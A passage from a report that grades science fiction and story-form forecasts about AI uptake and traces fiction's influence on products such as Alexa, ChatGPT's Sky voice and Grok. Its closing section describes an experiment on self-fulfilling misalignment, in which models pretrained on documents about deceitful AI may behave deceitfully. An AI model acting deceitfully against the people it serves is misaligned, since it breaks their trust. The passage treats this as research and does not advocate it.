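The grades give no good reason to trust novels over films. Of the claims graded as a hit, partial hit or miss, 8 of 18 from screen works were misses, compared with 10 of 41 from written works and the play. But six of the eight screen misses come from *Metropolis*, and without it only 2 of 10 screen claims were misses.

The way studios choose films is a better argument for novels. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski, who says that studios approve films based on past films, so an old portrayal of AI can survive for decades. Short story writers also repeat old ideas, even though they have no studio to please and a story costs almost nothing to print. Walton finds that many recent short stories are still about whether a machine can feel, love or rebel, as stories were in the twentieth century.

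Prose can also give a machine a self by accident, even when the story doesn't need the machine to be an actor, because novelists have to use verbs that people use about each other. Peter Watts's "Malak" is about a military drone that Watts describes as having no awareness. Walton points out that words such as "hesitated" and "uncertain" are still applied to the drone, and that calling it remorseless suggests it could have felt remorse.

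Having a business in the plot seems to help more. Works that have one scored hits on 14 of 35 claims (40%), compared with 9 of 44 (20%) for the others. Moving *Player Piano* to the other group would barely change this. The lack of misses means little, because few of the claims in these works include a date.

However, half of the 14 hits are flagged, nearly always because the practice already existed. If flagged hits don't count, the rates fall to 20% and 14%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Writers who put a company in the story did better mostly because they noticed what companies were already doing and assumed they would continue, which is a reasonable way to forecast but doesn't take much foresight.

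A workplace setting on its own doesn't make a story's forecasts more accurate. Much of *Metropolis* takes place at work, yet it has more misses than any other story in the set.

### The wrong machine and the right reaction

Defenders of these conventions would say that a robot makes a social consequence visible. Mrs Weston can see Robbie playing with her daughter Gloria, resent him and have him taken away, and the reader can watch it all happen in one house. If Gloria had been typing to a chatbot in her bedroom, her mother might have noticed nothing. Lawyers, Guns & Money, an American blog, describes another of Asimov's stories, "Satisfaction Guaranteed" (1951), in which a household robot at first repels a housewife and then attracts her. People have become attached to AI in much the same way, though few of them own a robot.

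Walton doubts that readers can separate the reaction from the machine. A story that repeats a mistake its readers already make will confirm it. Walton's example is Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023), in which a language model contains the complete text of every work its makers gave it. Real models can repeat some passages word for word, but they don't generally store their training texts, and many readers don't know that. Walton compares the genre to a charming, half-retired expert who hasn't kept up and keeps correcting the people who have. Walton also objects to portraying AI's harms as a machine uprising, because an uprising threatens everybody, while automated decisions and surveillance hurt some groups far more than others.

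Claims about form had 4 hits and 2 misses, and claims about social response had 8 hits and 5 misses. These rates are similar, so the grades don't support the defenders' view that stories are generally wrong on form and right on response. "Robbie" fits that view, with a robot nursemaid nobody can buy and a mother's objection that many parents would recognise, but it isn't typical.

The size of the group that reacts seems to matter more. Four of the five misses on social response are about crowds, cities or governments: Lang's revolt and his underground workers, Asimov's bans and Orwell's state without laws. The fifth is Samantha's departure. Seven of the eight hits are about what individual people or companies do, such as a mother who objects, a reader who unknowingly buys a novel written by a machine, or a company that fails and strands its customers. A small cast would produce this pattern,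 since a writer who follows a few people closely has a good chance of getting individual behavior right. But patterns are easy to find after seeing the grades, and this one would need testing on other works.

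## What tests show about forecasts written as stories

The novelists and film-makers graded so far mostly wanted to tell a good story. Other people have written stories as forecasts. Psychologists have good reasons to distrust this method, but Daniel Kokotajlo, an American forecaster who recently used it, has a record that compares well with ordinary predictions about AI.

### An invasion of Poland

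At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 forecasters from industry, universities and research institutes about the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, both in the same year. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%.

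These estimates can't both be right, because any future that contains both events also contains the break in relations:

P(invasion and break) = P(invasion) × P(break, given an invasion) ≤ P(break)

Suppose an invasion had a 2% chance of happening, and a one in four chance of ending relations if it did. The chance of an invasion that ended relations would then be 0.5%. The chance of relations ending for any reason includes that 0.5%, so it can't be lower. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

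Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people finding it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge the chance of both. The invasion made a diplomatic break easy to imagine, and people used that higher estimate as the chance of both events. Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America, giving it a 2.2% chance, but 3.1% when the question added that an earthquake in California would cause it.

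The problem gets worse as a story gets longer. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step reasonable may still think the ending is likely. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, the American AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

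The Istanbul result can also be read more favourably. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, and those who saw the plain version may not have thought of Poland. In that case the story corrected an oversight, and 0.14% was the worse estimate. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of judging probability.

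The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked political experts' predictions for about two decades, tested scenarios more directly. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to work through detailed scenarios, including ones in which Quebec left Canada, which its voters rejected by about one percentage point in a 1995 referendum. The experts raised their probabilities for many outcomes without lowering the others enough, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas were usually better forecasters, but they inflated their estimates most, perhaps because they could find a plausible route to almost any outcome.

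### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky made a different objection in a 2007 essay against generalising from fictional evidence. *The Terminator* is not evidence of how AI will behave, he argued, because a screenwriter invented its events to suit the plot. He also argued that once somebody mentions the film, people debate how far reality will differ from it instead of starting from what they know about AI. If he is right, the likelihood ratio for such a film is 1, because Hollywood would have made it whether or not machines were going to rebel.

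This argument is strongest when a writer chooses events because they are exciting. It is weaker when a writer knows the subject and chooses each event because it seems most likely to happen next, since the story then depends on evidence, though only the evidence the writer had. A project in Germany looked for such evidence in other people's novels, while Kokotajlo wrote his own stories.

### Novels as an early warning of war

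Project Cassandra began in 2017 as a collaboration between the German defence ministry and the Global Ethic Institute in Tübingen. Its leader, the literature professor Jürgen Wertheimer, believes conflicts appear in literature years before the fighting starts. In *Literature as a seismograph for crisis*, he complains that governments never consult literature when trying to foresee a crisis, and cites Ukrainian novelists who were describing the conflict in the Donbas from 2014.

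The researchers didn't look for a novel that described the coming war. Global Ethic Institute's *Project Cassandra* lists the indicators they used, which include a book's themes, whether the authorities censored it, and how widely and intensely people responded to it. The aim was to detect a conflict building up over three to five years. Wertheimer (2024), in *Project Cassandra*, sets out four steps:

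1. Read the literature of a region and collect observations.
2. Pick out the crucial points, score them and colour a map of the region's conflicts and emotions.
3. Develop stories that counter the dangerous ones.
4. Spread them.

One of Wertheimer's examples is *Stone Dreams*, a novel about pogroms against Armenians in Baku that the Azerbaijani writer Akram Aylisli published in December 2012. Aylisli went overnight from celebrated author to enemy of the state. Azerbaijani and Armenian forces fought for four days in April 2016 and for six weeks in a much larger war in 2020. Only the 2016 fighting falls within the project's three to five years, so whether the novel counts as a timely warning depends on which war is meant.

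It is also odd to credit literature with a warning that comes from censorship. When a government attacks a novelist for sympathising with the country's neighbours, the warning is the government's behaviour, which a newspaper reader could have noticed.

The project's main analyses covered Kosovo and Serbia from 1970 to 1999, Boko Haram and the Biafra conflict in Nigeria, and Algeria around its 2019 election crisis, all places where the trouble is known. Such cases can show that angry novels often come before wars, but not how often they appear when no war follows, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Testing the method would mean scoring many countries, publishing the scores and counting the wars five years later. The descriptions of the project report no such test. Project Cassandra says it does not predict "facts and events" and offers only to show potentials, which would be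 too vague to score. If the last two steps of the method worked, they would also make the forecast self-defeating.

Wertheimer also quotes a German newspaper's question about why the European Union hadn't known what Tom Clancy knew. Clancy's thriller *Command Authority*, in which Russia moves to take Crimea, came out in December 2013, about three months before Russia annexed it. The match is impressive, but thriller writers have set fictional wars in most parts of the world, so one could resemble a real war by chance.

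### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published "What 2026 looks like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote the most plausible account he could of the next year, then built on it year by year to 2026. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with him and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate".

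Its main claim about uptake was that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026. This was a bold forecast, as a note Kokotajlo added the day after publication put active chatbot users in China at 10 million. The forecast still turned out too low, since OpenAI alone has passed a billion weekly users. He also wrote that AI assistants would finally arrive in 2026, which he and Collier both count as correct.

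Kokotajlo's largest error concerned politics. In his story, companies and parties use AI for propaganda and censorship until American liberals and conservatives have separate internets by 2026. He told Collier that he got this basically wrong, although he isn't certain, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He had assumed that a dispute from 2021 would continue, when many technology companies seemed to him to be moderating posts in the left's favour, but some of those companies then changed sides. This error fits the pattern in the graded fiction, where misses on social response were mostly about crowds and governments.

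Spicer, who had mixed results when he tried to automate Arb's scoring, scored *What 2026 Looks Like* by hand in *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025). Of its 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024, he marked 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. (His published totals don't add up, so these are sums of his counts for each year.) The share he marked fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. He had the impression that the technical predictions did better than those about society, a pattern also found in the Big Three's essays.

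Spicer marked the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Marking this way leaves room for disagreement. In the story, for example, chatbots in 2024 are fun for a certain group of people, most of whom already use them, so growth has slowed. Spicer thought this was one of the worst predictions in the essay, but a reader replied that it seemed completely right. ChatGPT's growth in those years shows that Spicer was right.

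There is also a selection effect. Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and this essay was graded in detail partly because its forecasts had already begun to look accurate. Its sequel is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the years to 2027 month by month, with two alternative endings. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI does more and more of the company's research until the machines are better than people at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario in order, scrapped it and wrote it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

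The scenario AI 2027 is mostly about technology and the rivalry between the United States and China, but it includes some precise claims about ordinary people. By late 2026, the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, people who can manage teams of AIs are doing very well, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. By July 2027, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers. 25% of the public approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. One in ten Americans, mostly young people, considers an AI "a close friend".

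Two of these claims already look reasonable. The payroll records show young people losing ground in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, though that decline had begun before April 2025. The survey behind Elon University's companion report implies that about 8% of online adults call a chatbot a friend, though "friend" is a weaker term than "close friend".

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario by comparing the real world's pace with the story's on each numerical prediction. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so on that measure the world moved at about a third of the story's speed. The average across categories was about 65% of the story's speed in February 2026, and a preliminary update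 in July raised it to about 75%. A plain average of all 15 predictions, nearly half of which were about computing power, would already have given 75% in February.

OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the story, at an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but AI's scores on a well-known coding test rose much more slowly than predicted. So customers were quicker to pay than Kokotajlo and colleagues had expected, even though by this measure the product was worse than they had predicted.

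They judged most of their descriptive claims to be on pace, including one that AI agents, advertised as personal assistants in mid-2025, would struggle to find many users. Some of the claims were easy to get right, and the pair admit that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. They were wrong about competition. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the real lead at zero to two months. Leinster's story also has a single dominant company.

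| Work | Claim | Kind | Grade | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What 2026 looks like" | Hundreds of millions regularly talk to chatbots by 2026 | Users | Partial hit | |
| "What 2026 looks like" | Growth in chatbot use has slowed by 2024 | Users | Miss | |
| "What 2026 looks like" | AI assistants arrive in 2026 | Date | Hit | |
| "What 2026 looks like" | Political camps have separate internets by 2026 | Social response | Miss | |
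| AI 2027 | AI agents struggle to find many users in mid-2025 | Users | Hit | Already under way |
| AI 2027 | One company is at least three months ahead in late 2025 | Form | Miss | |
| AI 2027 | Junior software engineers struggle to find work by late 2026 | Social response | Hit | Already under way |
| AI 2027 | 10,000 people march against AI in late 2026 | Social response | Not yet due | |
| AI 2027 | 10% of Americans have an AI as a close friend by July 2027 | Users | Not yet due | |
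| AI 2027 | 60% disapprove of the leading company by July 2027 | Social response | Not yet due | |

### How the authors changed their dates

Many readers took the title of "AI 2027" as a firm prediction that superhuman AI would arrive that year. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median estimates were later. A median can fall after the most likely year because superhuman AI might arrive much later than expected but can't arrive in the past.

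By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly again in August. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to outperform human AI researchers some time in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They estimate that AI is already speeding up progress as much as it does five months later in the scenario. In August even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

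These dates matter for the claims about uptake because each event in the scenario leads to the next. Companies stop hiring programmers in July 2027 because OpenBrain has just released a cheap model that is better than its typical employee. If the model is a year late, the claim about hiring will probably be wrong too, and the one about close friends may be as well. Someone scoring the forecast would then count several misses with the same cause. Likewise, several hits may only mean that the story was right about one trend.

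Some of Kokotajlo's colleagues doubt the sequel, AI 2027. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit bet that, as of April 2028, it will prove less accurate than "What 2026 looks like". Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so Kokotajlo's side gains on average if its chance of winning is above one in nine. The team member who announced the bet, in AI Futures Project's post on reactions to AI 2027, disagreed with Kokotajlo about these odds and thought the team was "basically giving money away". Tetlock is one of the possible judges.

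### Predictions without a story

For comparison, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and marks them in the next edition. By July 2026 its team had marked 59 predictions and counted 53% of them as full hits. The latest edition marked 2 of 10 predictions as hits, which lowered the overall rate to 48%.

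| Forecasts | Looking ahead | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Full hits | With half credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What 2026 looks like", 2022–2024 | Up to about 3 years | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% | 67% |
| State of AI Report, 2018–2024 editions | 1 year | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 editions | 1 year | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The story did as well as the list while looking further ahead, but its predictions were probably easier. The report's team picks unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, and sets a deadline. Spicer took whatever predictions he could find in Kokotajlo's text, including the statement that in 2022 "the hype is building". Both sets of scores also come from people close to the forecasts or their subject. There is no sign in the figures that writing a story ruined Kokotajlo's forecasts, but they aren't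 evidence that it improved them.

State of AI Report did best on industry (adoption, products and what companies do), scoring 75% with half credit included. It scored only 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Kokotajlo similarly did well at forecasting what developers would build and how many people would use it, but badly on political conflict. This suggests that some of his errors came from the subject rather than the story form.

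A survey offers a second comparison. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes how the website AI Digest asked people for numerical forecasts, about half on AI's ability to do AI research and the rest on real-world effects such as revenue. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the respondents were too optimistic about the same coding test as AI 2027, and they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. AI 2027 also underestimated revenue, by about 10%, but its figure was for OpenAI alone, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that the story was more accurate.

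### Dates and numbers

Nobody could make such comparisons with most novels. A forecast can be scored when it gives a threshold and a deadline, and when the people scoring it agree on what counts. A poll would be enough to score the forecast "One American in ten considers an AI a close friend in July 2027." The claim in *Her* that romances with software are rare has no threshold, so anyone scoring it has to decide what counts as rare.

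Dates alone don't make a story's predictions testable. "What 2026 looks like" assigns every event to a year, yet Kokotajlo told Collier that some of his predictions about chip factories were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge. AI 2027 contains many more numbers, so it could be corrected in a way that a novel can't. When reality fell behind, it was possible to estimate by how much and move the rest of the story accordingly, instead of declaring the whole thing wrong.

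Numbers can also make a story look more careful than it is. The scenario's 10% for close friends is exact, but it is still a guess. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a similar forecast that didn't come from a story. Experts expected 10% of American adults to use an AI companion daily by 2027 and 30% by 2040, while the public expected 20% by 2040. Daily use is easier to count than friendship, so it is the better thing to ask about, even though a forecast about friendship is more informative about people's lives.

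### Finding the questions

Kokotajlo defends writing forecasts as stories mainly on grounds other than accuracy. He told Collier that a complete story is far less likely to come true than a few specific claims, and that he recommends ordinary forecasting as well. For him, writing a story is partly a way to test whether events fit together. A future that sounded absurd may turn out to consist of reasonable steps, or the writer may find holes in the plot that can't be fixed. A written scenario also helps people who argue about "fast" and "slow" progress find out whether they actually disagree.

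Kokotajlo's best example of a question he found this way is what chatbots should say about their own feelings, a traffic-jam question of the kind Pohl wanted. When his story reached 2026, with hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, he realised that users would ask whether the chatbots had feelings and that companies would have to decide on an answer. He guessed that companies would begin by training chatbots to deny having any, and that dissatisfied users would push them towards more interesting replies. He now thinks this was partly right. Companies did begin with denials and have since taken different approaches, but Collier doubts that the market was the reason, since Anthropic and xAI seem to have acted out of conviction.

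The evidence for this benefit is mostly what scenario writers report about themselves. Kokotajlo might have thought of the question anyway, and nobody listed the questions that the story failed to raise, such as one about cost. He expected assistants to play video games with their users, and admits that he should have done a rough calculation first, because processing live video is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue. A fair test would ask half of a group of forecasters to write a scenario before listing the questions they thought important, then check years later whose questions had mattered. Tetlock's experiments came closest, but they tested probability estimates, which the scenarios made worse.

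Forecasters may be able to avoid some of that harm by estimating each claim separately. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. In the plain version, 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When the students first had to estimate how many men were over 55, only 31% made the mistake. When they also had to answer in numbers of men out of 100, the figure fell to 11%. A scenario about AI has many more parts than these simple health questions, but forecasters can apply the same method. A forecaster who has imagined a country full of AI friends can ask how many people in 100 use a companion chatbot, and then how many of those would call it a friend.

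## How fiction reaches AI products through developers and training text

Science fiction can help cause what it describes. Engineers and company founders read the stories, and some of them try to build what they liked. AI companies also train language models on text that contains the stories. Of the claims graded so far, this report flags only two as self-fulfilling: talking aloud to a companion in *Her* and imitating a dead person in "Be Right Back". Whether it should flag more depends on how good the evidence of influence is.

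### A prototype on film

In a 2010 article, David Kirby, who studies how scientists advise film-makers, described the "diegetic prototype", a technology that works within the world of a film and is shown in a way that makes real people want to build it. According to Kirby, audiences come away believing that the technology is needed, harmless and feasible. Unlike a real prototype, which may break down in front of investors, the film version works in every scene, and the characters treat it as normal.

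Kirby contrasts this with the speculative scenario, an implausible technology that film-makers make look possible for the sake of the plot. Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* contains both. Nobody on the production expected to build Precrime, but the computer that its officers use to sort the mutants' visions was a serious proposal. To use it, Tom Cruise's character wears special gloves and moves images around a floating wall of them with sweeps of his hands.

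John Underkoffler, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, designed that computer. MIT News' *Manual control* traces it to a 1999 laboratory project called Luminous Room, which used light bulbs that could project an image onto a surface and record what was there. Planners could put model buildings on a table, and the system would draw the buildings' shadows for any time of day. Spielberg's crew met Underkoffler while looking for ideas at the Media Lab. For the film, he worked out a consistent set of gestures for the actors, as he would have for a real product.

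After the premiere, strangers wrote to ask Underkoffler whether the system was real. In 2006 he founded Oblong Industries, which sold an early, glove-controlled version to its first customer, the aircraft maker Boeing. He told MIT News that the cinema audience "might have been the world's largest focus group", and that simplifying the idea for the screen had prepared him well to simplify it for buyers. By 2014 Oblong's main product was Mezzanine, a conference-room system in which people move documents between screens with a wand.

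The film therefore influenced a real product by giving Underkoffler publicity and a reason to refine an invention that was already in the laboratory. It did much less for uptake. MIT Technology Review's *The Struggle to Spread the Minority Report Interface* (2011) described economics and user expectations as bigger obstacles than the technology. A *Wired* reviewer of another company's small sensor, which could follow individual fingers, thought that nobody would want to wave their hands around at work all day. Gesture control did best in video games, through the Kinect camera, which Microsoft stopped making in 2017.

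Cruise's character holds his arms up for only a few minutes of screen time, but an office worker would have to do it for eight hours. A diegetic prototype can convince people that a machine would be good to have without showing whether they would still use it a month later.

The film-makers also chose which ideas reached the screen. Spielberg brought in scientists, engineers and futurists to plan the Washington of 2054, and adopted even small suggestions from Underkoffler. Two experts on cities raised zoning laws but couldn't talk him out of filling Washington with towers. Proposals that looked good on film had an advantage, as Hermann would predict.

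### The *Star Trek* computer and Alexa

In the original *Star Trek* series of the 1960s, the crew of the *Enterprise* can speak to the ship's computer from any room, and it answers. Google and Amazon both had this computer in mind when they built their voice assistants. Google codenamed its assistant Majel, after Majel Barrett, the actress who voiced the computer, according to Fortune (2019). Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said in 2016 that the long-term vision for Alexa was to become "the Star Trek computer".

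In WBUR's *The Prime Effect* (2021), Brad Stone, a journalist who has written two books about Amazon, describes Alexa's origin. In late 2010 Bezos, a science fiction fan who thought people might one day control computers by voice, sketched the device with his assistant, Greg Hart. The sketch already had a mute button, and it raised the problem of connecting a machine without a keyboard to a wireless network. Bezos wanted a conversational assistant that could do almost anything, while his engineers and marketers wanted a music player that would work at launch, and they compromised. Bezos considered naming the assistant Samantha, after the witch in the sitcom *Bewitched*. Samantha is also the name of the AI in *Her*.

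*Star Trek* gave Amazon the idea of a voice in the room, with no screen to unlock, but it doesn't explain why Amazon built the device when it did. David Limp, the executive in charge of Alexa, said in Fortune's *The Exec Behind Amazon’s Alexa* (2016) that the soul of the product was to replicate the *Star Trek* computer. He also named as starting points Amazon's success with machine learning in its product recommendations and the rapid growth of its cloud computing business, which meant that a small, cheap device could leave the demanding computation to distant data centres.

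The *Enterprise* has nothing like Amazon's business model either. Limp said Amazon sold its devices at about cost and made money when owners later bought something, such as an audiobook. He named music as the most popular use, then mentioned ordering a car and controlling the lights at home. The engineers had guessed better than Bezos what people would do with the device. By 2026 people were asking computers about nearly everything, as Starfleet officers do, but mostly by typing into a phone.

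### *Her* and the Sky voice

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Scarlett Johansson to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, but she declined. By her account, he thought her voice would comfort people who were uneasy about AI. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a much more natural voice mode, and Altman alluded to *Her* on X, as Quartz noted. Johansson then said that one of the voices, called Sky, was "eerily similar" to her own, and hired lawyers to find out how the company had made it. OpenAI withdrew the voice.

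Altman told Fortune (2024) that the Sky voice was another actress's, that the company had cast her before it approached Johansson, and that the voice was "never intended to resemble hers". Records support his account of the casting. *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, describes a flier that asked for non-union actors with warm, engaging voices who sounded between 25 and 45. The Decoder (2024) adds that the briefings mentioned neither Johansson nor the film.

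There is therefore no good evidence that OpenAI copied Johansson's voice for Sky. The influence of *Her* on Altman is much clearer, because he tried to hire Johansson and then used the film's title to promote the launch. He wanted users to associate the product with a voice that film audiences had found appealing. In Kirby's terms, *Her* had shown that a talking AI could be benevolent, although the story ends with the AI leaving its owner.

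People had been talking to Apple's assistant, Siri, for two years when Spike Jonze's *Her* came out, so the film didn't give the industry the idea of a voice assistant. It may have made people more willing to become attached to one, but that is harder to prove than a resemblance between the voice in the film and a product's voice.

### Grok's name and manner

The clearest case of copying is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) says the company modelled it on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science fiction story, gave it "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak", and would have it answer "spicy questions" that other chatbots refuse. The Conversation explains that the name is a verb Robert Heinlein coined, meaning to understand something intuitively. Heinlein came last of the Big Three in Arb's scoring.

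xAI named *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as its source on the day it launched Grok, and no engineering constraint required the chatbot to tell jokes. But xAI copied selectively. In Adams's novel, the Guide is an electronic travel book that has replaced a more serious encyclopedia in much of the galaxy, despite its many omissions and errors, because it is slightly cheaper and has "Don't Panic" on the cover. This forecast the uptake of AI quite well, since hundreds of millions of people now put questions to free chatbots that sometimes make up the answer. People had started doing so with ChatGPT a year before Grok existed.

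Grok's borrowed personality hasn't made it a favourite, and it trailed five other assistants in Elon University's May 2026 survey.

### What researchers say they read

Bezos, Altman and Musk are unusual people, and journalists look for stories about them. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard studied ordinary researchers in *What AI researchers read*, interviewing twenty people working on AI in Britain about their leisure reading. They identified six roles for literature, and Dillon (2022) gives examples of each in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*.

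| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made a team working on networks want a "cooler interface" |
| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories helped to draw one researcher into cognitive robotics |
| Community | A major research centre has communal areas bearing the names of Asimov and Iain M. Banks |
| Communication | Researchers bring up *The Terminator* to explain why their work is nothing like it |
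| Ethical thinking | Andrei Tarkovsky's films helped one researcher to think about minds |
| Imagining social futures | Banks's Culture novels offer a detailed picture of where the research could lead |

Only the first role comes close to a story shaping a product, and even there the researcher said that Gibson hadn't supplied the team's ideas. Dillon writes that claims of direct influence are "actually very rare" and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people often say. Clarke's fictional space elevator did directly inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying and failing to design a pulley that would haul things into space.

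Twenty interviews can show what kinds of influence exist, but not how common they are. Career choice may be the most important of the six kinds for AI. If many people became roboticists because they loved Robbie, fiction's focus on machines with bodies would have reached laboratories through their staff, without anyone copying a particular robot. The interviews are too few to test this.

In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues looked for science fiction's influence by searching 5,812 papers from CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers, for the phrase "science fiction" and its variant spellings. It appeared 175 times in 83 papers. In 31 of these it was irrelevant to the research, for example when a participant in a study of internet searches had looked for science fiction books. Another 31 papers mentioned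 the genre in general, and 21 named a work or an author. So fewer than one paper in 100 used science fiction in any relevant way, and about one in 280 named a work or an author.

These figures probably understate the influence. The search would miss a paper that discussed *Minority Report* without calling it science fiction, and few engineers would cite a favourite television series. Mentions became more common from 2013, and 33 of the 83 papers appeared between 2015 and 2017, though the conference was also growing. Jordan (2018) wrote in *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research*, a plan for a larger study, that evidence of science fiction contributing to a particular product was typically anecdotal.

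### Would the products have come anyway?

A sceptic would say that founders choose their inspirations after they have built the product. Bezos made his remark about *Star Trek* in 2016, two years after Alexa went on sale. The *Star Trek* explanation is also more appealing than Limp's other two, because most people understand the ship's computer and few care about spare capacity in a data centre. Apple had put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, so people would have been talking to machines even if Bezos had never seen *Star Trek*.

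Evidence from before a launch is worth more. Staff normally choose a codename such as Majel while they are building the product, when they have no customers to impress. Bezos and Hart's drawing also dates from before the launch, but Stone's description of it mentions a mute button and a network problem, not a starship. Stone also reports that Bezos's enthusiasm for science fiction affected the project from the start, a claim based on his own reporting rather than an Amazon advertisement.

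The existence of rivals to Siri is weak evidence that voice assistants would have appeared without *Star Trek*. When several companies build the same thing at about the same time, people usually conclude that the technology was ready and no single inspiration mattered. But the designers at these companies had grown up with the same programmes, so *Star Trek* could have influenced all of them.

I think the sceptic is right that cheap cloud computing and better speech recognition would have produced talking devices in the 2010s without fiction, but wrong about some of the products' features. Those technologies didn't require a screenless speaker that waits in the kitchen for someone to address it, much less a chatbot with a rebellious streak. Fiction's influence is most plausible where engineers had to choose among several workable options.

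### When builders copy the warning

The British novelist Charles Stross objects to treating science fiction as a plan. He told Nautilus that little of the genre could serve as one once you remove everything that breaks the laws of physics, and that what remains is more often a "horrible cautionary warning" than a future anyone should want. He said futures like those of *Snow Crash* and *The Handmaid's Tale* are achievable but "absolutely shouldn't be built". In the same article, the American novelist Lois McMaster Bujold accepted fiction as brainstorming but not as product development, because fiction rewards drama rather than prudence.

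The advertising in *Minority Report* supports Stross's argument. As Cruise's character flees through the city, billboards scan his eyes and address him by name. A *New York Times* reporter found this "magnificently creepy", yet real companies paid a total of about $25 million to have their brands in the film, and some of its advertising consultants kept defending the idea as desirable. Several firms later tried to sell personalised billboards and shop displays, which technology journalists compared with the film. The ones they covered identified people by their phones or other means, not their eyes.

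Other cases fit Stross's complaint less well. The *Star Trek* computer and Adams's jokes aren't warnings. Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Iain Banks describes, but Big Think points out that billionaires have no influence in Banks's utopia, so Musk has misread a hopeful book rather than built a nightmare.

Whether or not the story was a warning, builders copied a device, a voice or a manner from it and left out the society around it. Nobody at Amazon could copy the *Enterprise*'s economy, in which the crew doesn't pay for answers, and an advertiser had no reason to copy the audience's disgust. Of the kinds of claim graded in this report, a story is therefore most likely to make its claims about form come true, and those matter least for uptake.

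### An experiment with training text

Researchers cannot observe how the 2010s would have gone without *Star Trek*, but they can train the same language model twice on different text and compare the results. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to find out whether what people write about AI affects how AI behaves. They suspected that a model trained on many accounts of deceitful machines might act deceitfully when told it is an AI assistant, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people it is meant to serve.

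Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to continue an enormous quantity of text. In post-training, it learns to behave as an assistant. Tice and colleagues pretrained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is small by current standards. The models differed only in their text about AI:

- One had ordinary web text.
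- One had the same text after software had removed documents about AI, including unfriendly references to fictional machines such as HAL. The software flagged about 9% of the text.
- One had ordinary text plus invented documents about badly behaved AI, amounting to about 1% of the total.
- One had ordinary text plus the same amount about well-behaved AI.

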